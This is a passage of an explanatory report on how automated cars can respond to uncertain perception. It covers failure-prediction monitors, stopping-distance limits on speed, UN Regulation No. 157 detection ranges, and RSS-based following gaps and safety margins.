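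### How well the signals predict failures

How well a monitor catches missed people can depend heavily on what it was built to predict. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors that reject photographs in which a detector might have missed someone, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With no monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs accepted by three monitors that measure distance from the training data, it found 65.1% to 65.5%. In those accepted by the team's own monitor, which was trained on examples of missed people, it found 84.5%. These were everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, and the advantage shrank in rain, snow and fog, where the detector found 71.4% of people with the team's monitor and 67% to 68% with the other three.

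Two studies tested signals against failures in the driving itself. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared an AI model's planned path with what the human driver did in recorded drives. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) let AI models drive in simulation and tried to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route.

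| Signal | Failure to predict | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera features | Plan far from the human driver's, or a new collision | 0.50 | Advani and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar features in the model's bird's-eye view | Plan far from the human driver's, or a new collision | 0.53 | Advani and colleagues |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path | Plan far from the human driver's, or a new collision | 0.90 | Advani and colleagues |
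| The car's motion, route command and planned path | Plan passing within 1 metre of another road user | 0.70 | Advani and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar features in the model's bird's-eye view | Large errors in the lane map | 0.73 | Advani and colleagues |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | Driving failure within 2 seconds | 0.72 | Liang and colleagues |
| Trained monitor of the model's internal features | Driving failure within 2 seconds | 0.83 | Liang and colleagues |

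Unfamiliarity was somewhat informative about errors in the lane map but almost uninformative about bad plans. The value of 0.90 comes from a monitor that receives no direct information about the surroundings. It works largely because some kinds of driving are harder to plan than others. In a related test on the direction of the planned path, the route command alone (for example, to turn) reached 0.80, because errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns only, every monitor was close to chance. A car that slowed down in response to such a signal would mostly slow down for turns, which it could do without an uncertainty signal. The value was only 0.70 for passing too close to other road users, the failure most directly tied to physical danger.

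Timing matters as well as ranking. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on a supervisory system for AI drivers, describes two simulated encounters in which a conventional uncertainty monitor failed. When animals crossed the road, the monitor never triggered. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, it produced a warning, but the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates the car required before acting, and the car hit her. These cases were chosen to illustrate the strengths of the paper's own system, so they do not show how often such monitors fail. The second case does show that a delay meant to filter out brief alarms can also keep a car from responding to a real hazard in time.

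Even a good warning may leave little time. Liang and colleagues tested their monitor on three driving models. For one of them, with the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary frames by mistake, the monitor caught 30% of the frames in the two seconds before a failure and gave at least one warning before about half of the failures. The share of its alarms that were genuine also depends on how rare failures are. The average lead time was about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught, or 0.70 seconds if missed failures count as zero. In 1.4 seconds, a car that brakes gently at 1 m/s² slows from 50 to about 45 km/h.

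## Lowering speed

Whether 45 km/h is slow enough depends on how far ahead the car can detect something it must not hit. Careful drivers already go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see is clear, a rule engineers call assured clear distance ahead. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, list it second among five safety requirements for normal driving, after keeping the vehicle stable. Unlike Leonie's 0.1 m/s per point, the rule derives a speed from the detection range.

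### From detection range to speed

A car that detects an obstacle does not brake at once. It travels on at full speed while the software confirms the detection and plans a response and while pressure builds in the brakes. The distance it needs to stop is therefore

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. Setting *d* equal to the detection range and solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

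*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², a range of 80 metres allows 23.7 m/s, or about 85 km/h. A range of 40 metres allows about 56 km/h. Halving the range lowers the allowed speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

| Detection range | Highest speed, braking at 5 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
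|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 36 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 30 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 40 m | 56 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 80 m | 85 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 150 m | 123 km/h | 98 km/h |

The last column matters because rain and snow shorten the view and make the road slippery at the same time. A car that adjusts for the shorter view but still assumes dry-road braking would drive at 56 km/h where 46 is the limit.

The range in the formula can be shorter than the sensor's. Czarnecki's slides treat the distance a vehicle can perceive as dependent on both sensor range and road geometry, with crests, curves and intersections as examples. A lidar that reaches 150 metres detects nothing beyond a bend 35 metres ahead, so the vehicle's speed has to be based on 35 metres. The formula also assumes the obstacle is stationary. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car needs room to stop as well. If it drives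 and brakes in the same way, each car can use only half the range, and an 80-metre range allows 56 km/h instead of 85.

A detection range also needs a probability. A detector may find a person at 60 metres in half of all images and at 20 metres in nearly all of them, so the usable range depends on how many misses the designers accept. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement for pedestrians on the roadway: detection within a range of 10 metres, a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error of at most half a metre, and a probability of missed detection of at most one in a billion. A car that met this requirement and braked at 5 m/s² could drive at about 27 km/h and still stop within 9.5 metres, the range minus the position error.

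### What a lower speed gains

Suppose the fog on the dusk street thickens, and the car first detects a person standing in its lane at 30 metres. At 50 km/h it covers 14 metres during the reaction time and has 16 metres left to brake but needs 19, so it hits her at about 20 km/h. At 40 km/h it needs 23.5 metres to stop, including the reaction distance, and stops more than 6 metres short of her. At 60 km/h it would hit her at about 43 km/h.

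The impact speed rises this steeply because each metre of braking removes the same amount of kinetic energy, so a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. A car that brakes too late collides before it reaches those metres. The car that was travelling at 60 km/h collides with about four and a half times as much energy as the one that was travelling at 50 km/h.

If perception never detects the pedestrian, the car does not brake for her. It hits her at 40 km/h instead of 50, with 36% less energy. The collision is still serious, but this reduction is the only benefit of slowing that remains when perception misses her completely. Other hazards call for a different response. A driverless car needs to stay out of deep water, such as that on the flooded road in San Antonio, at any speed.

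Slowing also gives the sensors more chances to detect a person before the decision point, the last place where braking can still prevent the collision. Suppose the sensors can detect her from 40 metres, though not in every image. At 50 km/h the decision point is 33 metres from her, so the car has half a second to detect her before reaching it, or about five readings at ten a second. At 40 km/h the decision point is 23.5 metres away, and the car gets about 15 readings. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of revealing her, the chance of missing her throughout would fall from 33% to about 4%.

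However, readings a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because the same fog, dark coat or gap in the training data affects all of them. In the road trial with the partly hidden stop sign, all five detectors missed the sign for 1.8 seconds at 40 km/h. Extra readings help most when the car gets new information as it approaches, for instance because the person fills more of the image. Tripling the number of readings of a stationary object also reduces the random error in its estimated position by a factor of about 1.7, but does not change any constant bias.

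### Speed and range in UN Regulation No. 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157 applies the stopping rule to automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. The manufacturer declares a system's forward detection range, which limits the top speed the manufacturer may specify. The table gives the regulation's minimum ranges, which assume braking at 5 m/s². The last column gives the reaction time each range leaves, calculated with the stopping formula.

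| Specified maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range | Reaction time left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 0.5 s |

Above 60 km/h, the minimum ranges suit a system that reacts in about half a second. A system that took one second would need 167 metres to stop from 130 km/h. With only 150 metres and braking at 5 m/s², it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 46 km/h. Braking at about 5.7 m/s² would prevent the collision, which is easy on a dry road but may not be possible on a wet one.

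For a system to be approved, a technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the authorities, must confirm on a track that the sensors detect road users at least as far away as the declared range. Because range and braking can be worse in some driving conditions, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. It must still be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. If fog cut the range of a car approved for 90 km/h from 75 metres to 40, the car would have to slow to about 56 km/h with a one-second reaction time, or 64 km/h with half a second.

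The manufacturer must show the technical service how the system adapts its speed and get the service's approval. The listed ways to deal with weather that shortens the detection range are to slow down, to prevent the driver from switching the system on, or to switch it off and return control to the driver. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision.

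These figures come from the version in force since January 2023, which raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the four supplements adopted by June 2025. They concern data recording, electromagnetic interference, lane changes and points of wording, and none of the summaries mentions detection range. A proposal sent for a vote in June 2026 could bring a larger change. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation No. 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems, so their manufacturers would not have to meet the figures in this table.

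### When the car misjudges its own range

Overestimating the detection range makes the calculated speed too high. If a car assumes a range of 80 metres when fog has cut it to 40, it drives at 85 km/h, detects a stationary car at 40 metres and hits it at 72 km/h. With an overestimate of only 10%, 44 metres instead of 40, it drives at about 60 km/h and hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. Underestimating the range by the same amount only makes the trip slightly longer, so it is sensible to use a cautious lower estimate in the formula and add a margin. Czarnecki's sample requirement includes such a margin as a buffer between the stopping point and the obstacle.

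Even a cautious estimate of detection range is hard to get while driving. Regulation No. 157 requires continuous self-checks, such as confirming that the system has detected an object at or beyond the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. This can expose a misaligned or failing sensor, but detecting a lorry at 150 metres in clear air is weak evidence of how far away the system could detect an unlit motorcycle in fog twenty minutes later.

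The car also cannot estimate its detection range just by recording the distances at which it first detects objects. An empty road gives it nothing to record, and on a busy road the record leaves out every object the car missed, which makes the range look longer than it is. Stored landmarks avoid part of this problem. If the map places a road sign at a known spot, the car can record how close it had to come before it detected the sign, and count a sign it never detects as a miss. But road signs are large and reflective, which makes them easier to detect than a person in a dark coat. Engineers would need test data to convert the range for signs into a range for people, and that conversion may change with the weather.

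### Slower than the traffic

On a city street, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h creates a small speed difference that most drivers behind can adjust to, though Leonie's engineers expected a permanently slower car to be overtaken more often. On a motorway, the stopping rule can require a much larger reduction in speed.

In fog that limits the view to 40 metres, an automated car must drive at 56 km/h or less to be able to stop for a stationary obstacle. A human driver coming up behind at 130 km/h also sees the car only at 40 metres and has to lose the whole speed difference within that gap. With the same reaction time and braking, they can do this only if the difference is at most 56 km/h, so the automated car would have to drive at 74 km/h or more. No speed satisfies both conditions. If the automated car drives at 56 km/h, the driver behind hits it at a speed difference of about 54 km/h, and if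 it drives at 74 km/h, it hits a stationary obstacle at the same 54 km/h. This conflict arises whenever the traffic behind is moving at more than twice the speed that the stopping rule allows.

The driver at 130 km/h is breaking the rule that the automated car is following, but that does not make a collision less likely. The weight given to each risk should depend on how common it is. Stationary obstacles are rare on motorways and fast traffic is common, which favours a compromise speed. The fog in the example also makes the slower car harder to see from behind, although its rear lights would usually be visible from further away than an unlit obstacle. A car with rear-facing radar can measure how fast the vehicles behind are approaching and choose its speed accordingly, or move to the slowest lane before slowing down.

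The danger of slowing down also depends on why perception is poor. If the automated car's camera is muddy but the air is clear, other drivers have no reason to slow down, but they can see the car from far away. A driver at 130 km/h needs about 63 metres of closing distance to match the speed of a car at 56 km/h, and an attentive driver on a clear day has several times that. The danger then comes from drivers who are not watching the road and from those who swerve around the slow car.

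How quickly the car slows is a separate choice. Braking gently, at 1 m/s², from 130 to 56 km/h takes 20 seconds and about 530 metres, and throughout that time the car is going too fast for the distance it can see. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 7 seconds and about 180 metres, but gives a driver following closely much less time to respond. An uncertainty signal that rises while the fog is still thin makes this choice easier, which is a reason to value an early warning over one that is merely accurate.

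Regulators have begun to consider when slow driving is a fault. The new UN regulation on automated driving systems covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, and Britain proposed revised guidance on that point in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the revision clarifies that automated vehicles may take part in normal interactions that require others to adjust their speed, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across traffic. Driving at 56 km/h on a motorway because of a dirty lens is harder to justify, especially if the car didn't need to slow down.

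### A racing car that slowed when unsure

The stopping rule needs a distance, but many perception monitors output only a measure of uncertainty. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, connected such a signal directly to the speed of a real car. The car races in a British student driverless competition, on tracks marked with coloured cones. Its standard software detects the cones by camera and lidar, plans a path and sets a target speed. The team added a classifier that uses the camera image to sort the track ahead into seven layouts: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A turn counts as hard when the track bends more than 60 degrees from the car's heading.

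The classifier is a random-set neural network. An ordinary classifier divides its belief among single classes, whereas this one can also assign belief to a set, such as "medium left or hard left", without choosing between the members. To get a single measure of doubt, the software spreads the belief in each set evenly over its members, which gives a probability *p* for every layout, and then calculates the entropy:

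*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Entropy is zero when one layout has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 2.81 for seven layouts, when all are equally likely. The entropy falls into one of five tiers, each of which corresponds to a fraction of the requested speed.

| Entropy | Speed, as a share of the planner's request |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
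| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 and above | Throttle cut, to a full stop |

The team trained three networks on 735 images and tested them on 184 others. The random-set network got 75.54% right, an ordinary network 67.93%, and a Bayesian network, which estimates uncertainty in its own parameters, 56.52%. The test set was small, and the random-set network got only 14 more images right than the ordinary one. The team also collected 268 deliberately ambiguous images, with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns, and did not train the networks on them. The random-set network had clearly higher entropy on these than on ordinary images, and it separated the two groups better than the other networks did.

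Manchingal and colleagues then drove the car on two courses. On the regular course, it stayed close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, slowed briefly in the more complex turns that followed, and at times almost stopped in the tightest sections. On the course with random and fallen cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6, and the car stayed well below the requested speed and repeatedly slowed almost to a stop.

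The runs show that a network's uncertainty can control a real car's speed in real time, but not that this made the car safer. The published results compare the requested speed with the reduced speed and give no lap times or counts of crashes or track departures. A car that drove at 60% of the requested speed everywhere might have done as well. Nearly stopping, as the car did on the regular course, would also be hazardous on a public road with traffic behind.

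The thresholds tolerate considerable uncertainty. An entropy of 2.2 corresponds to hesitating among four or five equally likely layouts. If the network were split evenly between a hard left and a hard right, the entropy would be only 1, and the car would continue at full speed towards a bend whose direction was unclear. The speed tiers also do not follow the severity of the mistakes. When the network mistook a hard right for an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31, which calls for 80% speed. When it mistook a hard right for a medium right, a far smaller error, the average was 2.45, which calls for 60%. These averages come from very few images, but they illustrate the ranking problem that AUROC does not reveal.

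The car does not slow down when the network is confidently wrong, or for anything outside the classifier's task, such as a stalled car on the track. Even in a simpler version of the test, with only straight, left and right as options, the network misclassified one image in eight. The speed percentages are also not based on stopping distance. A car at 60% speed needs 36% of its full-speed braking distance, and whether that is short enough depends on how much of the track ahead it can see, which the entropy does not measure. A stopping-distance limit could account for this, and the entropy could lower the speed further when the layout within view is unclear.

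## Widening following distance and safety margins

The stopping rule treats everything ahead of the car as stationary. This is stricter than necessary behind a moving vehicle, which also needs distance to stop. The car can drive faster than the rule allows if it keeps a long enough gap, and it can lengthen that gap when its perception gets worse.

### The RSS distance, term by term

The best-known rule for the gap belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They consider a bad moment in which the leader suddenly brakes hard while the follower, still unaware, accelerates for its whole response time and only then brakes to a stop. The gap is safe if the two cars still do not touch. The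 smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*r × *ρ* + ½ × *a*acc × *ρ*² + (*v*r + *a*acc × *ρ*)² / 2*a*own − *v*f² / 2*a*lead,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*r is the speed of the follower (the rear car), *v*f the speed of the leader (the front car) and *ρ* the response time. The follower may accelerate by up to *a*acc during that time and then brakes at *a*own or more, while the leader brakes at no more than *a*lead.

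Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The leader may brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*r × *ρ* | Travel during the response time | 12.5 m |
| ½ × *a*acc × *ρ*² | Extra travel if the follower accelerates | 0.3 m |
| (*v*r + *a*acc × *ρ*)² / 2*a*own | Follower's braking distance, now from 26 m/s | 67.6 m |
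| − *v*f² / 2*a*lead | Leader's braking distance | −39.1 m |
| Total | Smallest safe gap | 41.3 m |

If the gap falls below this value, the follower must brake at 5 m/s² or more once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always follows these rules never hits its leader from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the same result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

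The proof holds only while the leader brakes no harder than assumed. If the follower allows for braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows to 49 metres. Allowing for unlimited braking means treating the leader as stationary and requires 80 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set these values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

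The formula has no term for fog or darkness, so poor perception affects the gap only through the other quantities. Response time has a strong effect. If the software takes a full second to detect that the leader is braking, the gap rises from 41 to 60 metres.

Fog also limits how far the follower can drop back. If its detection range shrinks to 40 metres, a follower at 25 m/s would lose sight of the leader at the gap the rule requires, so it has to slow down as well. At 15.6 m/s (56 km/h), it can stop within 40 metres with a one-second reaction time, and the rule requires a gap of only about 20 metres with the parameters in the table.

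### A range of speeds instead of one

If the follower can measure the leader's speed only to within 2 m/s, the leader may be travelling at 23 m/s rather than 25. It would then stop in 33 metres instead of 39, and the safe gap would be about 47 metres. If the leader were travelling at 27 m/s, 35 metres would be enough, but the follower cannot safely assume the higher speed.

An oncoming car is more dangerous at the higher end of its estimated speed range. RSS has a separate formula for this case that adds the stopping distances of both cars. If each travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², they need about 161 metres. If the oncoming car may be travelling at 27 m/s, they need 12 metres more. No single cautious speed estimate is therefore safe in every situation, and the software has to keep the whole range of possible speeds.

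*PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and Intel, extends this idea to everything the car perceives. It replaces the single estimate of the road situation with a set of possible situations, chosen to contain the true one with a stated probability. A speed becomes a range of speeds, and if a pedestrian may be standing or walking, the set includes both cases. An object that the software cannot classify gets a broader class. The car may take only actions that RSS permits in every situation in the set.

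*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the stated probability is a lower limit on the probability that the permitted actions are safe. This is because the actions are safe whenever the true situation is in the set, and may still be safe when it is outside.

The table below lists the gaps that the method gives for the cars at 25 m/s. It assumes that errors in the leader's measured speed are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

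| Chance that the leader is slower than assumed | Assumed leader speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the measurement itself) | 25 m/s | 41 m |
| 16% | 24 m/s | 44 m |
| 2.3% | 23 m/s | 47 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21.3 m/s | 52 m |
| 1 in a billion | 19 m/s | 58 m |

Reducing the risk from 2.3% to one in a billion takes only about 11 metres of extra following distance if errors are normally distributed, but this figure is unreliable. A normal distribution may describe everyday measurement noise well and still be badly wrong about rare errors. For instance, the tracker might confuse the car ahead with a faster one in the next lane, which could make its speed estimate wrong by 10 m/s. Few test programmes are large enough to show how often this happens.

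Some perception errors need less protection than this. In PURSS, a misperception is irrelevant to safety if the set of safe actions stays the same. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* uses this to set different requirements for different perception tasks. Detecting whether something is blocking the lane, and locating it to within 5 centimetres, requires an error rate of one in a billion under all conditions in the operating domain. Telling whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a stationary object requires an error rate of only one in 10,000, for 90% of the time, because a car that is unsure can treat the object as stationary and stop. Czarnecki also concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in reducing risk further ahead.

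Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, attach the probability to the safety envelope, the space that a vehicle must keep free around itself so that it can avoid a collision. The RSS gap is one part of this space. Their condition is

*P*(true envelope > applied envelope) ≤ *β*,

where the true envelope is the one the car would use if it perceived everything perfectly, and *β* is the risk that its designers accept. With *β* = 2.3% and only the leader's speed uncertain, the answer is again 47 metres.

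The two approaches can differ when several quantities are uncertain. If the leader's maximum braking is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², setting each quantity two standard deviations towards its dangerous end gives a gap of 51 metres. Both are unlikely to be that bad at once, so if the errors are independent, a gap of about 49 metres keeps the combined risk at 2.3%.

In a simulated motorway merge, Bernhard and colleagues could trade safety against performance by changing the accepted risk, *β*. The bound limits how often the envelope is too small, but not how much too small it can be. The bound also depends on perception's uncertainty estimates, so a detector that becomes overconfident in fog would make the real risk higher than *β*. The envelope limits the planner from outside, whereas some planners compute such margins themselves while comparing paths.

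A safety margin that varies with perceptual uncertainty need not affect driving all the time. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a method that corrects a driving system's perceived state at run time, including the distance to the car in front. Steering usually stayed close to that of a controller with perfect information, but deviated where the track curved slightly more and the expected perception errors grew.

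### Estimating how hard the leader can brake

A controller can also start from a fixed worst case and shorten the gap when its information is good. Groß, Adler and colleagues simulated this for the friction between the leader's tyres and the road in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022). More friction lets the leader brake harder, so underestimating it is dangerous. The worst case was a friction coefficient of 1.1, which allows braking at almost 11 m/s².

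Two of the designs work like an alarm. A supervisor receives a single friction estimate, with a fixed margin already added, and the probability that the result is still too low. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the supervisor uses a friction value of 1.1 instead. The other two designs receive the whole probability distribution and choose the lowest friction value that meets the threshold, so the following distance changes gradually with the uncertainty. Each type comes in two versions, one with a fixed threshold and one that accepts more risk while a driver is supervising.

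| Design | Average gap, 0.1 s response | Average gap, 0.8 s response | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m | – |
| Uncertainty set once, at design time | 13.7 m | 32.4 m | 0.9 m |
| Supervisor, fixed threshold | 12.6 m | 31.3 m | 2.0 m |
| Supervisor, adaptive threshold | 12.3 m | 31.0 m | 2.4 m |
| Margin selector, fixed threshold | 10.6 m | 29.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Margin selector, adaptive threshold | 10.4 m | 29.0 m | 4.3 m |

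The best design shortened the gap by about 29% with the fast response and 13% with the slow one, though the reduction in metres was the same. Using the whole distribution instead of an alarm doubled the reduction, while adapting the threshold added only about 0.3 metres. Groß and colleagues also point out a risk in adapting the threshold, since ISO 26262 warns against dividing driving into such fine categories that each one appears to need less protection.

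These savings depend on the simulated conditions. Both vehicles drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h, and the friction estimates had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.075. The accepted probability of an estimate being too low was one in 100,000 with a supervising driver and one in a million without one. The weather frequencies add up to 465 days a year, so they can serve only as relative weights.

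When the standard deviation was 0.1 on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the designs saved nothing. For a one-in-a-million risk, the controller has to add almost five standard deviations to the estimate, which takes it past 1.1. With less precise information, the controller would have been no safer or more efficient than with the fixed worst case.

The comparison also varies only the leader's friction. A slippery road under the leader would by itself justify a shorter gap, but the follower will soon reach the same surface and brake less well too. A complete controller must account for the follower's reduced braking, which usually lengthens the gap. Groß and colleagues leave open how errors in successive estimates depend on one another. A one-in-a-million risk per estimate could mean very different risks per hour, depending on whether errors occur singly or persist for minutes.

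*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the RSS limits based on both road and visibility conditions. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, labels the camera image with the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. Software converts the labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score from 0 to 1. Lower friction reduces the braking and steering the car may use, and lower visibility widens the following margin.

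Braking and steering share the same grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres can provide about 3.9 m/s² of acceleration in total. If a bend requires 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, about 3.4 m/s² is left for braking, so a gap that is safe on a straight road may be too short in the bend.

In simulation, the controller completed every trial and outperformed two others, one of which also used a vision-language model. Adapting to friction and adapting to visibility each contributed to the result. But the weather label can only be clear, heavy rain or dense fog, so in thin fog on a street at dusk, the margin would be either too short or too long.

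### Platoons, where the gap is what degrades

In a platoon, several vehicles drive close together and report their movements to one another by radio. Short gaps save fuel and road space, but they are safe only while each vehicle learns very quickly that the one in front is braking. Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, designed a controller that lengthens the gap as this information gets worse. Its rule is

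gap = gap at standstill + response time × speed.

Each failed sensor or radio link adds a constant to the response time. The values of these constants were left to simulations and tests. With plausible values, a standstill gap of 3 metres and a response time of 0.4 seconds give a following distance of 13 metres at 25 m/s. If losing the lidar adds 0.1 seconds and losing the radio link to the vehicle in front adds 0.2, losing both increases the distance to 20.5 metres.

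The constant for a failed sensor also depends on which other components still work. While the radio works, the lidar only has to help identify which messages come from the vehicle in front, and a rough distance is enough. Without the radio, the lidar must measure the distance precisely, so losing it adds more to the response time. If a vehicle loses contact with the platoon's lead vehicle, it can rely on messages from the vehicle directly ahead. If it loses both links, it falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control. If its distance sensors also fail, it stops as far to the right as possible and warns other road users.

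The short gap assumes that neighbouring vehicles brake about equally well. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the response time is 0.4 seconds, the RSS formula also gives about 13 metres. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 27 metres even with a response time of 0.1 seconds. Zarrouki and colleagues therefore assume that each vehicle keeps at least the safe distance for its own braking ability.

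When a failure suddenly makes the gap too short, the follower needs time to widen it. A vehicle that drops back at 1 m/s needs 7.5 seconds to go from 13 to 20.5 metres, and if the leader brakes hard before then, the follower may hit it. Braking harder would open the gap faster but leave the vehicle behind with less room. To avoid both problems, the platoon would have to keep some spare distance from the start, which would reduce the benefit of driving close together.

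Zarrouki and colleagues wrote 11 contracts, each pairing an assumption about the system with a guarantee, to test the controller in simulation. The contract for switching to ordinary cruise control guarantees only that the switch happens "eventually", not that the gap widens in time. They designed the controller for a one-eighth-scale model car and assumed fast, reliable fault detection. The controller returns to the short gap when a fault clears, so an intermittent radio link could make the vehicle drop back and close up repeatedly. The hold time that prevents such switching in speed control would help here too.

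### Cut-ins and narrow passages

On an open road, other drivers can move into the gap that a cautious car leaves. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has a rule against reckless cut-ins, but it applies to the driver who cuts in, and the car behind still has to respond to the cut-in.

Suppose the follower keeps 47 metres at 25 m/s, and a car 4.5 metres long moves into the middle of the gap at the same speed. About 21 metres remain, roughly half of what RSS requires. Under the strict rule, the follower must brake at 5 m/s² for about 0.7 seconds after its response time, losing some 13 km/h. The driver behind may not expect this, and Regulation No. 157 classes any harder braking as an emergency manoeuvre. Braking at 1 m/s² is gentler but leaves the gap too short for about three seconds.

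After a car cuts in, the follower must drop back by about 20 metres before it can return to 25 m/s, which takes 20 seconds if it drives 1 m/s slower than the new leader. If another car cuts in every 20 seconds, the follower never regains its gap. The new leader's speed may also be more uncertain at first, because the tracker has had less time to measure it. A longer gap is therefore most useful where cut-ins are rare, such as on a single-lane road.

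*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) illustrates how wide a cautious gap can become. The open-source driving software Autoware.Universe followed another vehicle in 120 runs without a collision. Its shortest time gap while cruising ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5, compared with 1.7 seconds in the RSS example. At 50 km/h, 8.5 seconds is about 118 metres, which leaves room for several cars to move in.

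Wider side margins can stop an automated car altogether. Suppose 3 metres are free between a parked van and a queue of oncoming cars, and the automated car is 1.9 metres wide. Driving through the middle leaves it 55 centimetres on each side. If the car requires a basic clearance of 30 centimetres plus two standard deviations of position error, it needs 50 centimetres when the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, so it can pass. In fog that doubles the standard deviation, it needs 70 centimetres and stops, although it would physically fit.

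van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, describes this problem for safety filters, which override commands that would take a vehicle out of a safe region. When the filter allows for errors in the estimated position, it can leave the vehicle stuck in a narrow passage even though a safe path exists. In a street, the car could instead wait for the queue to move, or use the time at low speed to measure the van's position better.

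### Objects that perception missed

As Fränzle and Hein note, a car can safely pass an obstacle whose position it has misjudged, provided the error is smaller than the safety margin. A margin doesn't help with an object that perception never detected, because there is no estimated position to add it to. If the software misses a stationary lorry, the RSS formula has no vehicle ahead to apply to and requires no gap. PURSS could include the lorry among its possible situations, but only if perception reported some doubt about whether the lane was clear.

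*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) designs a cruise controller for a leader that sometimes disappears from the detections. During a gap in detection, the controller keeps using an estimate of the relative speed, because the design assumes that the leader drives at constant speed. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails when the leader starts to brake. A leader braking at 8 m/s² slows by 29 km/h in one second without detection. If the follower has to allow for such a second on top of its normal response time of 0.5 seconds, its safe following distance at 25 m/s grows from 41 to 79 metres, almost as long as if the leader were stationary.

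Detectors can also lose an object after detecting it, as some did in the stop-sign runs of Vassilev and colleagues. A tracker can bridge a short interruption by keeping the object in memory, but only if the object has been detected at least once.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats missed detections separately from errors in position or speed. It assigns each new measurement a probability of revealing a danger at a given position relative to the robot. As measurements accumulate without a detection, the expected distance to the nearest undetected danger grows, so the robot can count on a larger margin. For a car on an empty-looking road, this favours driving more slowly. The result depends on the assumed detection probability, and repeated readings that all miss the same hidden object, as in the stop-sign trial, would make the road ahead seem safer.

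## Restricting manoeuvres and operating conditions

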